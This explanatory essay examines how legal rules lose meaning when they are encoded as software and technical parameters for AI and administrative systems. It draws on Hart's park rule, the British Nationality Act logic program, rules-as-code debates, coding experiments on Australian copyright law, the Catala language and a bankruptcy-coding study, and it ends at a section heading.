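# Loss of meaning when legal rules are turned into code and technical parameters for AI systems

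## How a legal rule becomes something a machine can run

Encoding a legal rule means writing it in a form that a computer can execute. Tax authorities, benefit agencies and software firms have done this for decades, mostly with rules about money and dates. Developers of artificial intelligence must now do something similar with less precise duties, such as the duties to avoid discrimination and to keep a system safe. Someone has to turn such a duty into program logic, a statistic, a numerical limit or a written instruction before a machine can act on it. People who study this work ask about the fidelity of a coded or measured version of a rule, meaning how closely its results match those of applying the law itself.

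Turning a statute into a working system takes several stages. First, someone chooses an interpretation of the legal text. Someone then writes that interpretation as a formal rule, or finds a measurable quantity to stand in for the legal concept. Engineers build the system, usually relying on an intermediary, which is a document or tool that sits between the statute and the system, such as a benchmark, a software toolkit or a technical standard (a specification agreed by a standards body). Once the system is running, a person receives a decision from it, such as a fine, a payment or a refusal.

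### A park rule on its way to a fine

A town might want a camera at the gate to enforce the rule "no vehicles in the park", which legal philosophers often use as an example.

The text doesn't say whether a bicycle is a vehicle, so the town's lawyer defines a vehicle as "anything with a motor". Choosing one reading where the text allows several is called disambiguation. Under this definition, bicycles may enter but motorised wheelchairs may not, although a park keeper would probably have let both in.

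The camera cannot detect motors, so the programmer uses speed and counts anything that passes the gate faster than 20 kilometres an hour as a vehicle. Speed is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the legal concept, and 20 kilometres an hour is the threshold, the value at which a legal consequence follows. As a result, the ban doesn't apply to a car that enters at walking pace but does apply to a fast cyclist, whom the lawyer meant to allow.

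The programmer adds an image-recognition toolkit to keep dogs and sprinters out of the results. Its makers labelled their images for counting road traffic and classed electric scooters as "pedestrian", so the system ignores scooters too, though nobody in the town chose this or knows about it. The installer then links the camera to the register of number plates. The cyclist again escapes a fine because bicycles have no plates, but the system flags an ambulance because nobody wrote an exception for one. The fine goes to the ambulance's registered owner, although the rule was aimed at the driver.

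### Open texture

The park rule comes from the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who used it in 1958 against the American "legal realists". Hart thought they exaggerated the uncertainty of law by focusing on hard appeal cases. He argued that a rule has a core of clear applications surrounded by a penumbra of doubtful ones. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, suspects that Hart took the idea from a real 1931 dispute over whether an airplane was a "vehicle" under a federal statute on stolen vehicles.

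Hart called the doubtful fringe "open texture" in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). A general word may work smoothly in ordinary cases, but at some point its application will be indeterminate. A motor car is clearly a vehicle, but people can argue either way about roller skates. Hart traced this to two limits on lawmakers. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so they have not settled what they want in the combinations they did not foresee. Those who banned cars from the park preferred quiet to driving, but they never weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. Whoever decides that case has to settle the rule's aim as well as the word's meaning. Hart therefore warned against fixing a term's meaning by declaring a few features of the plain case necessary and sufficient, as the town's speed threshold does. This gives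 certainty, but it settles "in the dark" questions that people can reasonably settle only when they arise.

Lon Fuller, of Harvard, answered Hart with the example of a military truck, in perfect working order, that some patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. In ordinary speech the truck is a vehicle, but Fuller doubted that the rule covered it, and held that nobody could tell without asking what the rule was for. He thought Hart treated interpretation as commonly a matter of fixing the meaning of individual words. On Schauer's account, Fuller largely accepted what Hart said about the penumbra and was attacking the core, the idea that language alone could ever settle a case. If Hart is right, a programmer can encode the core and send the remaining cases to a human being. But the code may fail on the cases that looked safest if Fuller is right, and nothing in the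 program will flag the failure.

Provisions differ in how wide this fringe is. A determinate provision, such as an age limit, applies in ways that are predictable and widely agreed. An open-ended provision, such as one that refers to "undue hardship" or "appropriate accuracy", leaves judgement to whoever applies it. The difference is one of degree. Hart pointed out that even a duty to charge a "fair rate" has extreme cases that everyone would recognise. An age limit, in turn, can be hard to apply to a person with no birth certificate.

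### The British Nationality Act program

Fidelity loss is any difference in result or scope between a legal rule and its technical version that nobody with legal authority decided on. It takes three forms: the technical version can omit part of the rule, add something the law does not contain, or give a fixed answer where the law left the judgement to a person. The program that most later work in the field descends from illustrates all three, partly through mistakes that its makers foresaw.

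Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, encoded a large part of the 1981 Act that defines British citizenship. They used the logic behind Prolog, a programming language in which the programmer states rules of the form "A if B and C" and the machine works backwards from a question to the facts it needs. They chose the Act because it was relatively self-contained and, in the summer of 1983, had no case law yet to complicate it. They credited Layman Allen with observing, as early as 1957, that putting rules into logical form helps drafters find unintended ambiguities.

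The program had to record when a person became a citizen. The Act did not spell this out, so Sergot and colleagues added content of their own. They assumed that ordinary citizens by birth acquire citizenship at birth and that abandoned infants acquire it on the day they are found. They acknowledged that the second assumption only approximates the Act, which treats foundlings as though they met the ordinary conditions of birth, and this suggests they are citizens from birth. But nobody knows a foundling's exact birthday, and the day of discovery was easier to use.

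The rule for abandoned infants was hard to encode because it involves negation. Under the Act, a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". A natural encoding makes the child a citizen if it is *not* the case that the child was *not* born to such a parent. Prolog, however, ordinarily treats "not P" as true whenever it fails to prove P. With both parents unknown, the program would fail to find a qualifying parent, conclude that the child had none, and withhold citizenship, although the provision is meant to give the child the benefit of the doubt. Sergot and colleagues repaired the rule so that the program checks the parents' status only after the user has identified both of them. They called the repair reasonable for most practical purposes though not entirely satisfactory.

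The Act also contains phrases that call for judgement, such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English". The group left these as open conditions, so the program might answer that Peter is a citizen *if* he is of good character. They knew of a more ambitious method, which derives rules of thumb from past cases, but did not use it in this program, noting that such rules do not reliably cover every case. A rule like "no convictions in ten years" would have given users a complete answer, but it would have taken the decision away from the official who is supposed to make it.

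The group found the exercise encouraging overall. The text was less imprecise than they expected, and where it was unclear they could usually identify the intended meaning easily. However, they had run only a limited number of test cases. They also conceded that, although a programmer can prove that a program follows from its specification, there is no equally rigorous way to prove that the specification matches the statute. No later programming language has removed this limitation. The group developed their specification by trial and error, rewriting earlier rules when later sections of the Act showed that they needed to change.

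### When a difference is not a loss

If the town council had passed a by-law banning anything that moves faster than 20 kilometres an hour, the camera's threshold would have been the law. Legislatures often arrange for this kind of precision. Hart described statutes that require an industry to charge a "fair rate" or provide a "safe system" of work and then leave an administrative body to specify what counts, sometimes after hearing arguments on both sides. A regulator who properly adopts a number has the authority to make the rule more definite, but a contractor who writes the same number into the code does not, so the contractor's number is a fidelity loss even if it is sensible.

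Legislatures can also write laws so that they are easier to automate. Diver's *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* cites the Danish policy of basing legislation on simple rules and unambiguous terms wherever possible, so that agencies can automate more cases and officials exercise less discretion. Code that follows such a statute may be entirely faithful to it. The reduced discretion may be a serious problem, but parliament is responsible for it, not the programmer.

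Diver reports that the Child Poverty Action Group, a British charity, found that the interpretation of the law built into Universal Credit, the United Kingdom's digitised welfare benefit, diverged from the legislation. The design also left officials without workarounds that might have softened the result, such as taking a claim earlier than usual when fairness called for it. The charity did not blame digitisation itself and thought more careful design could have avoided some of the trouble.

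### Three jobs for encoded law

Universal Credit and the nationality program apply a law to people. Legal constraints can also be encoded inside an AI system to govern what the system does. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Wiles, 2026) writes the terms of a contract into the operating code of an imagined robotic guard dog, which can then produce a traceable legal justification for each action. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much larger system, with a registry that ties every AI agent to an identifiable legal person and machine-readable legal instruments that software evaluates each time the agent acts, under the law in force at that moment. The system remains a design, and the paper lists empirical validation among its open questions.

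The third job of an encoded rule is to test whether an AI system complies with a legal duty. An assessor measures some property of the system and compares it with a threshold. The rule does not decide anyone's case directly, but a poor test can lead the assessor to approve a noncompliant system that then decides thousands of cases.

The park rule works differently in each form. As a law applied to people, it leads to fines for drivers who break it. As a built-in constraint, it stops a delivery robot at the gate. As a test, it might require a company's robots to stay out of parks on 99 per cent of their trips, which would allow them to enter on the other 1 per cent.

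### How much law can anyone compute?

Harry Surden, an American law professor, points out that computers already apply some law quite well. Tax-preparation programs such as TurboTax contain a model of the personal income tax code, and the US tax authority routinely accepts their results. In *The Variable Determinacy Thesis*, Surden (2011) explains this by how few choices are left to officials. Officials may have a choice about which laws to apply, how to read them, or whether to make an exception, and every such choice makes the outcome harder to predict. Where explicit rules, narrow wording, formal procedure or a habit of restraint removes these choices, outcomes can become predictable enough for a computer. Determinacy on this view depends on how institutions behave as well as on how rules are drafted. Income tax is computable partly because officials do not routinely go outside a fixed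 body of statutes, regulations and interpretations to rule against taxpayers who relied on it. If they began to, outcomes would quickly become uncertain, even under the same wording.

Surden does not expect a computable legal system. He thinks areas as settled as income tax are probably few compared with the rest of the law, and finds it hard to imagine software deciding most free-speech disputes satisfactorily. Wiles adds that tax software also succeeds for a reason that has little to do with legal language. Its inputs are mostly numbers that somebody has already digitised, and illegal results come mainly from manipulation earlier, when people sort real events into accounting categories.

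The "rules as code" movement wants governments to do the encoding themselves. It began in New Zealand, where the government's *Better Rules for Government Discovery Report* (2018) argued that pre-digital rulemaking methods can produce a mismatch between policy intent and implementation. Mohun and Roberts (2020) made the fullest case for the idea in *Cracking the Code*, an OECD working paper that does not represent the organisation's official views. They observe that every firm and agency currently translates the same statute into its own software, with its own inconsistencies and errors. They propose that government publish an official machine-executable version beside the text, and that drafters and programmers write the two together so that each can correct the other.

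Mohun and Roberts recommend starting with prescriptive rules that people use often, chiefly those on eligibility and calculation. They accept that some laws, such as a law against hate speech, may work better if they stay general. Their best argument is that in a digital administration somebody will turn every rule into precise instructions anyway, so the choice is between doing it once in public and doing it many times out of sight. In 2020 they knew of no large-scale use in any government, and they left open what legal status the coded version should have and how to correct its errors.

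The New Zealand researchers Tom Barraclough, Hamish Fraser and Curtis Barnes argue that every rule in natural language needs interpretation, so a programme of coding only the "objective" rules would have none to code. *Rules as Code will let computers apply laws and regulations* (The Conversation, 2020) similarly argues that whoever codes a rule must also code an interpretation of it. Diver argues that in a constitutional system where only courts can declare authoritatively what an enactment means, code is one more interpretation and should never have legal force. People also find this interpretation unusually hard to question, because the code executes at once and those affected may not realise that anybody made a choice. Diver also worries that drafters who work in code may come to think that whatever they cannot formalise is not worth including in legislation.

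In practice the two camps disagree less than this suggests. According to the summary in the New Zealand Law Foundation's *Legislation should not be code, but law as code is the future* (2021), Barraclough and his co-authors oppose enacting statutes as code, which they say would weaken the judiciary and give the executive too much power. Yet they consider coded models of the law useful, and even recommend redrafting New Zealand's Resource Management Act with the movement's methods. Their premise does not refute Surden's argument either, because he can accept that a rule was interpreted as long as people no longer dispute the interpretation. But it does undermine the hope that a coder can pick out the safe provisions at a glance and transcribe them. Sergot and colleagues chose an unusually tidy statute, and its rule for foundlings contains no phrase as vague as "good character", but making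 that rule run still required an invented date and a rebuilt "not".

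## Deciding what the text means

Sergot and colleagues had to decide when a foundling becomes a citizen before they could code the rule. Everyone who turns law into code makes such decisions, often in a few seconds and without recording them. A misreading is hard to find later because code that correctly implements it runs without an error message.

### Where the choices come from

Some statutes openly require judgement. Section 36 of Australia's Copyright Act 1968 covers people who authorise somebody else's infringement, and a court must consider, among other things, whether they "took any reasonable steps" to prevent it. The word "reasonable" gives the court discretion, and a coder who reads it can at least see that there is something to decide.

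Ambiguous language can be hard to spot because readers tend to settle on one meaning without noticing the other. Syntactic ambiguity comes from grammar. For example, a grant for "schools and hospitals in rural areas" may or may not be open to a city school. Semantic ambiguity comes from the meaning of a word. The University of Pennsylvania's *Syntactic ambiguity in the courts* mentions arguments over whether a fish is a "tangible object" and whether someone who trades a gun for cocaine "uses" a firearm. In anaphoric ambiguity, a pronoun could refer to more than one person, as when a seller must inform a buyer "before they move the goods". Pragmatic ambiguity can remain even when every word is clear. If a contract defines two contractors and then requires "the contractor" to insure the site, the wording doesn't show which one must do so.

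Provisions can also conflict. Section 31 of the Copyright Act reserves the copying of a work to the copyright owner, while section 40 lets other people copy it fairly for research or study. Lawyers treat section 40 as an exception, but a coder has to rank one rule above the other before a program can resolve the conflict. A single sentence can also contain a conflict. Australia's National Health Act stated that a pharmacy authority "must comply with the relevant guidelines", although guidelines ordinarily only advise. In *Smoker v Pharmacy Restructuring Authority*, the court had to decide what this meant. It traced the odd wording to an earlier agreement between the minister and the pharmacists' guild, which a coder working from the statute alone would not have seen.

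### One "unless", two rules

Allen and Saxon (1994), in *Controlling Inadvertent Ambiguity in the Logical Structure of Legal Drafting*, imagine a company by-law under which a director "shall not vote" on the choice of officers "unless that member is present" when the board meets to elect them. Both readings of the by-law bar absent directors from voting. Reading A leaves directors who attend free to vote or not, while reading B requires them to vote.

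| What the director does | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
| Stays away and does not vote | Complies | Complies |
| Stays away and votes | Breach | Breach |
| Attends and votes | Complies | Complies |
| Attends and abstains | Complies | Breach |

If V stands for "the director votes" and P for "the director is present", a director complies with reading A whenever V implies P, and with reading B only when V and P are both true or both false. The readings differ only when a director attends and abstains, which complies with A but not B. Most people would choose A here. But "the agency shall not pay the allowance unless the applicant has registered" has the same structure, and an applicant who has registered would prefer B, which would require the agency to pay.

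The words "shall not" can also be read in four ways. They may simply forbid the absent director to vote. They may mean that the vote counts although the director was wrong to cast it, that it is void although casting it was no offence, or that it is both void and forbidden. Software that counts votes has to treat these readings differently. Two readings of "unless" and four of "shall not" already give eight versions of one short by-law. In other work, the same two researchers drew 48 interpretations, of varying strength, from a two-sentence provision. Instructions to language models are ambiguous in the same way because people also write them in ordinary prose.

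### Ambiguity that somebody wanted

After nearly four decades of reading legal texts, Allen and Saxon concluded that ambiguity of logical structure is mostly accidental, while vague words are mostly deliberate. They based this on experience rather than a count, but the motives they list for vagueness are familiar. A vague word can leave a decision to a court or an agency, let the law adapt without new legislation, or help a bill pass when its supporters disagree.

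Suppose one party in a coalition wants a fixed list of repairs that landlords must make, the other wants no list, and they settle on "reasonable repairs". A coder who turns this into a list of five repairs gives the first party the list it failed to win in parliament. Legislative drafters sometimes leave an ambiguity in place because they lack the authority to resolve it, and a coder has even less authority.

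To address accidental ambiguity, Allen and Saxon offer drafters 35 defined terms in capital letters, such as MUST NOT and IF AND ONLY IF. Drafters may still write ambiguously, but Allen and Saxon want them to know when they are doing so.

Code can also represent more than one reading of a rule. Allen and Saxon (1991), in *More IA needed in AI*, complained that legal expert systems, programs that reason from encoded rules, each embodied only one of many possible structures, and they built a prototype to help users deal with the alternatives. Poulin and Bratley, in *Legal interpretation in expert systems*, describe a design that stores conflicting interpretations of the same provision and uses a higher layer of rules to select among them, so that each answer is internally coherent. Keeping several readings suits software that advises a lawyer, but a system that must pay or refuse a claim eventually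 has to settle on one.

The OECD's *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (2026) takes up Mohun and Roberts's idea of official code beside the legal text. In this version, only the text is binding, and interpretive and discretionary elements remain visible in the code instead of becoming fixed rules unnoticed. The consultation also claims that such code "eliminates the translation gap between legal text and practical application". The code can't fully do both, because wherever it leaves a judgement open, someone still has to get from the text to a decision.

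### What the code should be faithful to

Legal translators have argued about similar choices for more than a century. When Rossel translated the Swiss Civil Code from German into French in 1907, he put clarity for French-speaking readers ahead of the exact wording, and critics attacked him for it. Canada later began to treat its legal translators as co-drafters, who may reword a text so long as they keep its effect. Translation scholars disagree about what a translator should preserve, and three of their answers apply to code. The "reasonable steps" provision in section 36 shows how these answers differ.

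*Fidelity to text* means keeping the code as close as possible to the wording of the legislation. The user answers yes or no to a question such as "Did the person take reasonable steps?" Computer science students tended to treat discretionary terms this way in an experiment with a bankruptcy statute. The coder does not decide what is reasonable on anyone else's behalf. But the program presents this question of judgement as if it were a factual question, such as one about a date, and gives users without legal training little more help than the Act itself. According to COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, the legislative drafter Matthew Waddington similarly argues that code should be traceable to the legislation and should not add assumptions about how agencies will implement it.

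Under *fidelity to legal instrument*, the coder tries to preserve the law's intended effect by reading section 36 with the rest of the Act, its purpose, the explanatory memoranda and the binding parts of court judgments. The program might still ask a yes-or-no question, but it would warn the user that the answer requires legal judgement, that following an industry code of practice is relevant, and that the Act's list of considerations is not exhaustive. Lawyers would test fidelity by results, and this approach comes closest to meeting that test. However, the coder must be able to both program and interpret statutes, and must still predict what courts will do when judges disagree.

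*Fidelity to function* starts from what the client needs. A video-hosting company that wants to avoid liability might tell its coder to count its steps as reasonable only if it removes a reported file within 24 hours and warns the uploader. This gives the company a definite answer and a margin of safety, but it can no longer claim that its code represents the law. That is harmless while the company applies the rule only to itself, but if a regulator used the code to decide who had broken the law, the 24-hour limit would become a fidelity loss.

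### Three coders and the Copyright Act

In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2024) measured how much trained people differ when they encode the same text. In late 2020 they recruited three legally trained research assistants who had already worked together on a project to encode Australian legislation. In the first week, the assistants encoded sections 40, 41, 41A and 42 of the Copyright Act, the fair-dealing exceptions for research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. Each had up to seven and a half hours, worked without contacting the others, and did not consider case law.

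In the second week they encoded sections 31, 32 and 36, which cover what copyright is, which works have it and what infringes it. This time they spent two hours together drafting "atoms", the basic true-or-false statements from which coders build rules, such as "the work is a computer program", before coding separately again.

A program compared the files in pairs. It divided the number of atoms two coders shared by the average number they had written. Coders with 60 and 40 atoms who shared 10 would score 20 per cent. It scored rules in a similar way. Because the program compared strings of characters, an extra "the" or a change of tense could make two atoms count as different.

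On this measure, the coders' files from the first week shared about 4 per cent of their atoms and none of their rules, and one coder had written 106 atoms where another had written 47. After the joint meeting, atom similarity reached 58 per cent, but rule similarity was still only 1 per cent. The researchers then cleaned the files by standardising capitals and tenses, deleting filler words and repairing rules that would not run. Cleaning raised the first week's scores to 40 per cent for atoms and 17 per cent for rules, and the second week's to 85 and 39 per cent. Cleaning left the meaning mostly unchanged, so much of the original difference was only in form. Even with an agreed vocabulary and cleaned files, about three-fifths of the rules had no match.

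The team had presented early results in *Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code* (2021), and a practitioner who encodes legislation responded in a blog post, *ICAIL 2021*. The practitioner objected that different code may behave identically, and that the team had not established whether the coders understood the sections differently or just coded the same understanding differently. A better experiment would give every coder a target interpretation, specify how the rules should behave under it, and test whether they do.

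This is a fair criticism, and some of the published differences are harmless. One coder may write "if A or B, then C" as a single rule and another as two. Other differences look harmless but can change the result. Section 31 gives authors a rental right in certain works "other than a computer program". One coder wrote a single rule with the condition "not a computer program", while another wrote a general rule and an exception for programs that overrides it. Witt and colleagues call both technically sound. In the logic they used, however, a rule applies only once all its conditions have been established. If the system has no information about whether the work is a computer program, the general rule grants the right but the single rule does not apply.

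Some differences concerned the law's meaning. Section 40 lists matters to which "regard shall be had" in judging whether copying for research or study is fair. One of the three coders recorded these matters as ordinary statements and so lost the obligation to consider them. Another merged "research or study" into one atom, although an Australian court had considered research and study separately.

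To catch such errors, Witt and colleagues propose a procedure they call legal alignment, based on how Australian courts read statutes. The coder reads the provision, rereads it in the context of the whole Act, and considers parliament's purpose. If doubt remains, the coder turns to the courts' standard presumptions about wording. The coder then returns to the text, writes the code and tests it against decided cases. Where a judgement must stay open, the coder marks the atom's description with an asterisk so that later users know a person must interpret the term. Coders could not have used the similarity score to determine which treatment of "research or study" was legally safer. The team did not measure how much the procedure improves accuracy, and ran only preliminary tests against selected cases.

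There were very few coders, and they encoded different sections each week. Witt and colleagues argue that because the sections changed, growing familiarity with the text can't explain the improvement. But the later sections may simply have been easier to encode consistently than the fair-dealing exceptions.

### A second attempt in Dhaka

In *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology*, Bhuiyan, Governatori and Saqi (2025) gave eight law students at the University of Asia Pacific in Dhaka the same sections, plus section 46, to encode. Governatori had also worked on the earlier experiment. The researchers divided the students into two groups of four and taught them to fit each phrase into one of five sentence patterns, such as subject, predicate and object. The students then had to identify what the provision requires or permits and divide it into "if" and "then" parts. The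 groups encoded sections 31, 32 and 36 while the researchers monitored them, and the remaining sections on their own. Afterwards the researchers matched by hand any atoms and rules that differed in wording but had the same meaning.

| Condition | Atoms: raw | Atoms: reconciled | Rules: raw | Rules: reconciled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witt and colleagues, working alone | 4.27% | 39.62% | 0% | 16.85% |
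| Witt and colleagues, after agreeing atoms | 57.64% | 84.86% | 1.01% | 38.72% |
| Bhuiyan and colleagues, unaided | 46.83% | 58.22% | 18.05% | 37.5% |
| Bhuiyan and colleagues, monitored | 88.9% | 97.53% | 86.7% | 97.33% |

The students scored high under supervision, but their supervisors had designed the method they were testing. Without supervision, the two groups matched on just over a third of their rules, even after the researchers had reconciled the wording by hand. That is still about twice the match rate of Witt's coders in their first week, on nearly the same sections, although matching by meaning allows more matches than the cleaning Witt's team did.

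Teams can also agree closely while making the same mistake. Section 31 introduces its definition of copyright with "unless the contrary intention appears", a stock phrase that ordinarily allows a word to have a different meaning elsewhere in an Act. In the model encoding that Bhuiyan and colleagues print to illustrate their method, a contrary intention means that no copyright subsists in the work. Two groups trained on that example could both repeat the error and agree perfectly. This limits what an agency can learn from a routine check in which two teams encode a law independently.

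### Officials disagree too

Defenders of encoded law can reply that officials and judges also read the same provision differently. Suppose a benefit rule has two plausible readings and 30 of an agency's 100 caseworkers take the wrong one. If all 100 share the work equally, about 30 per cent of claimants get a wrong decision. If the agency instead picks one caseworker at random and encodes that person's reading, the chance of a wrong reading is still 30 per cent, so on average the code makes no more errors than the staff did. But either every affected claimant gets a wrong decision or none does. Encoding also removes the conflicting decisions that might have exposed a wrong reading, because neighbours with the same facts now get the same answer.

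Uniform treatment has value, and an agency that finds a mistake in its code can correct it for everyone at once. A staff manual also imposes one reading on a whole agency, but caseworkers can depart from it when the result looks absurd, and a claimant's lawyer can read it. The comparison with officials therefore works best for code that people can inspect and staff can override, and is much weaker for a system like Universal Credit, whose design removed officials' workarounds.

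*ICAIL 2021* goes further and argues that courts are not the only source of authoritative interpretations. Agencies apply laws long before any judge has considered them, and on this view a reading that everyone accepts is authoritative enough. This is reasonable for an age limit. But Diver warns that people may not realise anyone chose a reading. Someone whose software treats "research or study" as one thing may never learn that a court separated them.

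Coders in Australia also cannot ask a court in advance what a rule means. Witt and colleagues explain that the constitution limits federal courts to disputes over an immediate right, duty or liability, so a coder's reading can apply to everyone until someone it has harmed brings a case. Legal errors in robodebt, the Australian government's automated welfare-debt system, produced hundreds of thousands of wrongful debts and led to a class action settlement worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars.

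## Writing the reading as program logic

Even when nobody disputes what a rule means, a coder still has to arrange it so that a machine can execute it. Take an invented allowance for unemployed people:

1. The allowance is 600 dollars a fortnight.
2. A full-time student receives nothing.
3. A full-time student who cares for a child receives 400 dollars.

Paragraph 2 makes an exception to paragraph 1, and paragraph 3 makes an exception to that exception. A reader without legal training can see that a student with a child gets 400 dollars, any other student gets nothing, and everyone else gets 600 dollars.

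### Exceptions in ordinary code

In most programming languages the rule becomes a chain of conditions:

```
if student and cares_for_child:
    allowance = 400
else if student:
    allowance = 0
else:
    allowance = 600
```

The computer works down the chain and stops at the first condition that holds, so the programmer had to write the paragraphs in reverse order. If the test for students came first, it would also catch student parents, and they would get nothing. The line with the 400 dollars would still be in the program, but the computer would never reach it, and no error message would appear.

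In *Catala*, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) observe that legislators usually state the general case first and limit it afterwards, while programmers list the most specific cases first. In Panthéon-Sorbonne's *Interview with Denis Merigoux and Liane Huttner on the CATALA project*, Merigoux blames this difference for some of what is lost when legal texts are turned into code.

Amendments cause more trouble. Suppose parliament adds a fourth paragraph, under which a person over 60 receives 700 dollars. It is unclear from the text what a childless student of 62 should get. The programmer has to put the new condition somewhere in the chain, and may not notice that this decides the question. The claimant gets 700 dollars if the new condition comes before the student line and nothing if it comes after.

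### Exceptions in a language built for law

Catala, the language that Merigoux and colleagues designed with the help of lawyers, lets the coder keep the order of the statute and say which paragraph overrides which:

```
scope Allowance:
  label paragraph_1
  definition allowance equals $600

  label paragraph_2 exception paragraph_1
  definition allowance under condition student
  consequence equals $0

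  exception paragraph_2
  definition allowance under condition
    student and cares_for_child
  consequence equals $400
```

A scope groups the definitions that belong to one part of the law. The rest rests on default logic, in which a conclusion holds unless an exception defeats it. The Catala compiler gathers the scattered definitions into nested expressions of the form ⟨exceptions | condition :- value⟩. With S for "student" and C for "cares for a child", the allowance becomes

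⟨ ⟨ ⟨ | S and C :- 400 ⟩ | S :- 0 ⟩ | true :- 600 ⟩

To evaluate such an expression, the computer tries the exceptions first. If exactly one produces a value, that value is the answer. If none does, the computer checks the condition. If the condition is true, it returns the value to the right of the condition; otherwise it returns nothing. If two or more exceptions produce values, the program stops with an error.

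That last case matters for the 62-year-old student. A coder would probably enter the new paragraph as a second exception to paragraph 1. Both exceptions would then apply to this claimant, with neither ranked above the other, so the program would halt. Merigoux and colleagues regard such a halt as a sign of either a programmer's mistake or a fatal flaw in the law. The halt is inconvenient for the claimant, but it brings the question to someone's attention. This happens late, because the program accepts the conflicting definitions and fails only when an older student applies.

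Catala doesn't prevent every mistake, because the coder still has to spell out whom each exception covers. Paragraph 3 is already marked as an exception to the student rule, so a coder might write only "cares for child" as its condition and leave out "student". A parent who isn't a student would then get 400 dollars instead of 600, because the computer checks an exception before it checks whether the rule underneath applies.

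Merigoux and colleagues tested the language on real statutes, including section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts the profit from selling one's home if the seller owned it and lived in it for two of the last five years. Later paragraphs cap the exemption at 250,000 dollars, raise the cap to 500,000 for certain married couples, and deny the exemption to anyone who has used it in the past two years. Someone who encoded only the opening paragraph would get many cases wrong. The team also had to make implicit points explicit. For example, the periods of ownership and residence need not overlap, and "two years" means 730 days because a tax regulation counts every year as 365 days.

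The designers of Catala, a programming language for law, recommend that a programmer and a lawyer write the code together, with each paragraph of the statute printed above its translation into code. While encoding the rules for French family benefits, they found a bug in the government's own software. They also used a proof-checking program to prove that the core steps of the compiler preserve a Catala program's meaning. The proof does not show that the program matches the statute, which is the gap Sergot and colleagues had conceded.

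### Languages for different readers

Libal (2023), in *Legal linguistic templates and the tension between legal knowledge representation and reasoning*, takes three requirements for encoded law from earlier work. The code should represent the legislation faithfully, a machine should be able to draw all the relevant conclusions from it, and people should find it easy to validate and maintain. Libal thinks no current system meets more than one of these requirements. A rich language can follow the nuances of a statute but is hard to compute with, while a simple one is easier to compute with but can't follow those nuances. Libal considers validation good if a lawyer who has checked the encoding can be held accountable for it, which is hard to expect of a lawyer who can't read the encoding.

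Logical English goes furthest towards making legal programs readable to lawyers. Robert Kowalski, who also worked on the British Nationality Act program, developed it as a restricted form of English that a computer can run as a logic program. A lawyer can read a rule such as "a person receives the allowance if the person is unemployed and it is not the case that the person is a student" without training. Exceptions are usually written as negative conditions like this one, and their plain wording can mislead a lawyer. The program ordinarily handles "not" as Prolog does, so it accepts the condition that the person is not a student even when the person's student status is unknown.

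LegalRuleML, a format from the standards body OASIS, has separate tags for obligations, permissions and prohibitions. It can also record when a rule is in force, which rule overrides another and where two interpretations compete. Its obligation tag would have recorded the duty to "have regard" that one of Witt's coders lost. But the tags don't calculate anything, so somebody has to connect them to a reasoning program and decide how that program should treat them. Most lawyers would probably also find the files hard to read.

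OpenFisca, an open-source platform that began in France, suits taxes and benefits. A coder writes a formula for each quantity, such as a benefit of 600 dollars that falls by half of any income above 200:

benefit = max(0, 600 − 0.5 × max(0, income − 200))

This style makes it easy to handle rates that change every year and calculations for a whole population. Exceptions have to be written as ordinary conditions again, which brings back the problems of the if/else chain. The formulas have no built-in way to represent a duty, and a phrase like "undue hardship" has to be entered as an input that someone else has already decided.

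Moving rules between these languages is becoming easier. *About rule languages and interoperability* (Colpaert, 2026) describes how Kowalski and Miguel Calejo translated example programs from 21 rule systems, including Catala and LegalRuleML, into Logical English or an extension of it that handles events. They checked each translation against the original system's own engine or an independent reference. Such a check can catch meaning lost between two computer languages, but if the first program misreads the statute, the error will carry over into the translation. Colpaert considers the file format the easy part. In most administrations, policy officers, lawyers, analysts and developers each hold part of the interpretation, and nobody signs off on the rule that actually runs.

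### Fifteen teams and a bankruptcy statute

Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, watched people do this work. Between April and December 2021, they recruited 25 participants through the mailing lists of a large American university. Nineteen were computer scientists, all advanced students or recent graduates with some industry experience and no graduate training in law. The other six were second- or third-year law students who had worked in legal jobs but never studied computer science. Five computer scientists worked alone, eight worked in pairs, and six each worked with a law student, which made 15 teams.

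Each team received a laptop, starter code for a small website and a short extract from section 523(a) of the US Bankruptcy Code. Bankruptcy normally releases people from their debts, but this section lists debts that survive it. The extract covered debts from fraud, embezzlement and similar wrongs, debts for domestic support such as child support, and obligations to repay educational benefits. The educational obligations survive "unless" keeping them would impose an "undue hardship" on the debtor and the debtor's dependents. The teams had to build a tool that questions a member of the public and predicts whether the section applies. They could use the internet and had up to five hours, including a warm-up exercise, but took about three on average.

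The researchers chose the extract because it mixes determinate and open-ended law. Courts agree that each debt needs its own assessment, so someone who owes both child support and student loans can't get relief from the child support but may still get it from the loans. The researchers tested every tool on invented debtors with different combinations of debts. Only two of the 15 tools gave correct and complete advice, one built by two computer scientists and the other by a team that included a law student. The other five tools that a law student had helped to build failed.

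Some tools stopped as soon as the user reported one debt that would survive bankruptcy, so a parent who owed child support never learned about possible relief from student loans. Some computer scientists thought that anyone who had ever paid child support could not file for bankruptcy at all. Several teams decided that a fraudster could escape a fraud debt by taking out a student loan. One pair found this odd but coded it anyway because "that seems like what it's saying".

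The count of 13 should be read with some caution, because the instructions asked for a prediction of whether the section applied to the user's case, and a team could take that as a request for a single yes or no. A tool that stops at the first "yes" answers that question, though it leaves the user badly informed. The wording of the instructions does not justify the student-loan loophole.

This result is consistent with Surden's view that computers can apply predictable law, since courts do treat these debts predictably. But a coder can still misunderstand the rule that produces those predictable outcomes. The computer scientists spent a median of seven minutes on legal research, against 31 for the law students, and many treated the wording of the extract as sufficient. Testers can at least find mistakes in coding determinate law. A single test using an invented debtor with two kinds of debt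 would have revealed errors in most of these tools.

### "Undue hardship" becomes a poverty line

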